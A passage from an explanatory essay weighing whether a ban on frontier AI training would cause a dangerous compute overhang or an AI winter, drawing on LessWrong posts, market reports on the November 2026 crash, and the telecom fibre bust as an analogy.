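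Governments could also keep training hardware from accumulating. One commenter on the LessWrong post preferred delaying chip factories to limiting training, because developers can make up five lost years of programming more easily than five lost years of factory construction. Inference-only chips would give ordinary users more computing power without adding much to what developers could train on. Governments would have to start either measure early in the ban, since they can't undo a 390-fold increase in general-purpose chips on the day it ends. Stein-Perlman notes that policies that make compute more expensive, or slow the spread of ideas, clearly don't create an overhang the way a limit on training might.

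### Or would progress fail to restart?

Some opponents of a pause expect slow progress after it ends, rather than a sudden jump. At the end of November 2026, the pseudonymous LessWrong user wolajacy predicted in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have* that a pause "probably equals an AI winter", a long period in which money and interest disappear. Wolajacy argues that AI progress is driven by steadily improving chips and rapidly growing investment. Investment depends on momentum and market mood, so it would be hard to restart, leaving developers with only the improvement in chips. At that rate, 30 per cent a year, a tenfold increase in compute would take almost nine years, compared with 17 months at the current fivefold annual growth.

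This is a reason not to pause according to wolajacy, who thinks never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. Heninger also expects investors to leave but doesn't regret it, and had used much the same reasoning to argue that a pause would probably not cause a dangerous jump.

Markets reacted when AI companies discussed slowing down. NDTV's *AI's Wobbly House Of Cards Puts Markets And US Economy At Risk* reported in September 2026 that the calls for restraint had helped end a tentative recovery in chip shares, which were 19 per cent below their June peak. In November a stock market crash erased about $3 trillion in market value. President Trump blamed the Democrats' victories in the midterm elections, and some commentators said investors were fleeing regulation.

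MacCarthy and Klaus dispute this explanation because AI shares had already fallen before the election. They blame a growing belief that revenue would not match investment. Gartner had estimated in October that the $7 trillion of spending through 2030 would bring in only $3.6 trillion of related revenue. If MacCarthy and Klaus are right, investment can collapse without a ban, and a slump that followed a ban might have come anyway. The crash also suggests that investors already nervous about revenue could panic if governments banned the next generation of models.

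Other investors expect demand for compute to survive a slowdown. In *Are we slowing down AI progress?*, the asset manager Invesco thinks demand comes mainly from better models and wider use, and that a slowdown would threaten only the first. It expects demand to keep rising as existing abilities become cheaper and more people use them. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* similarly argues that today's models could support years of growth, but only with more data centres. Both pieces appeared before the November crash, and Invesco was discussing a voluntary slowdown, which it doubted companies would carry out.

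A slump would remove much of the overhang. Companies with little income can't save their training budgets, and factories with few orders don't build up a large stock of chips. A critic can reasonably be unsure whether to expect a slump or an overhang, but shouldn't count the full danger of both against the same ban.

A short ban might still lead to a crash and then a jump in capability. When the telecoms boom ended in 2001, the companies that had laid too much optical fibre went bankrupt, and later buyers got the fibre cheaply. AI chips don't last as long, since they wear out or become obsolete within about five years. A developer that survived a one-year ban and a crash could buy its failed competitors' data centres at a discount and start training almost at once. After a ten-year ban, most of the chips in those data centres would be worn out or obsolete.
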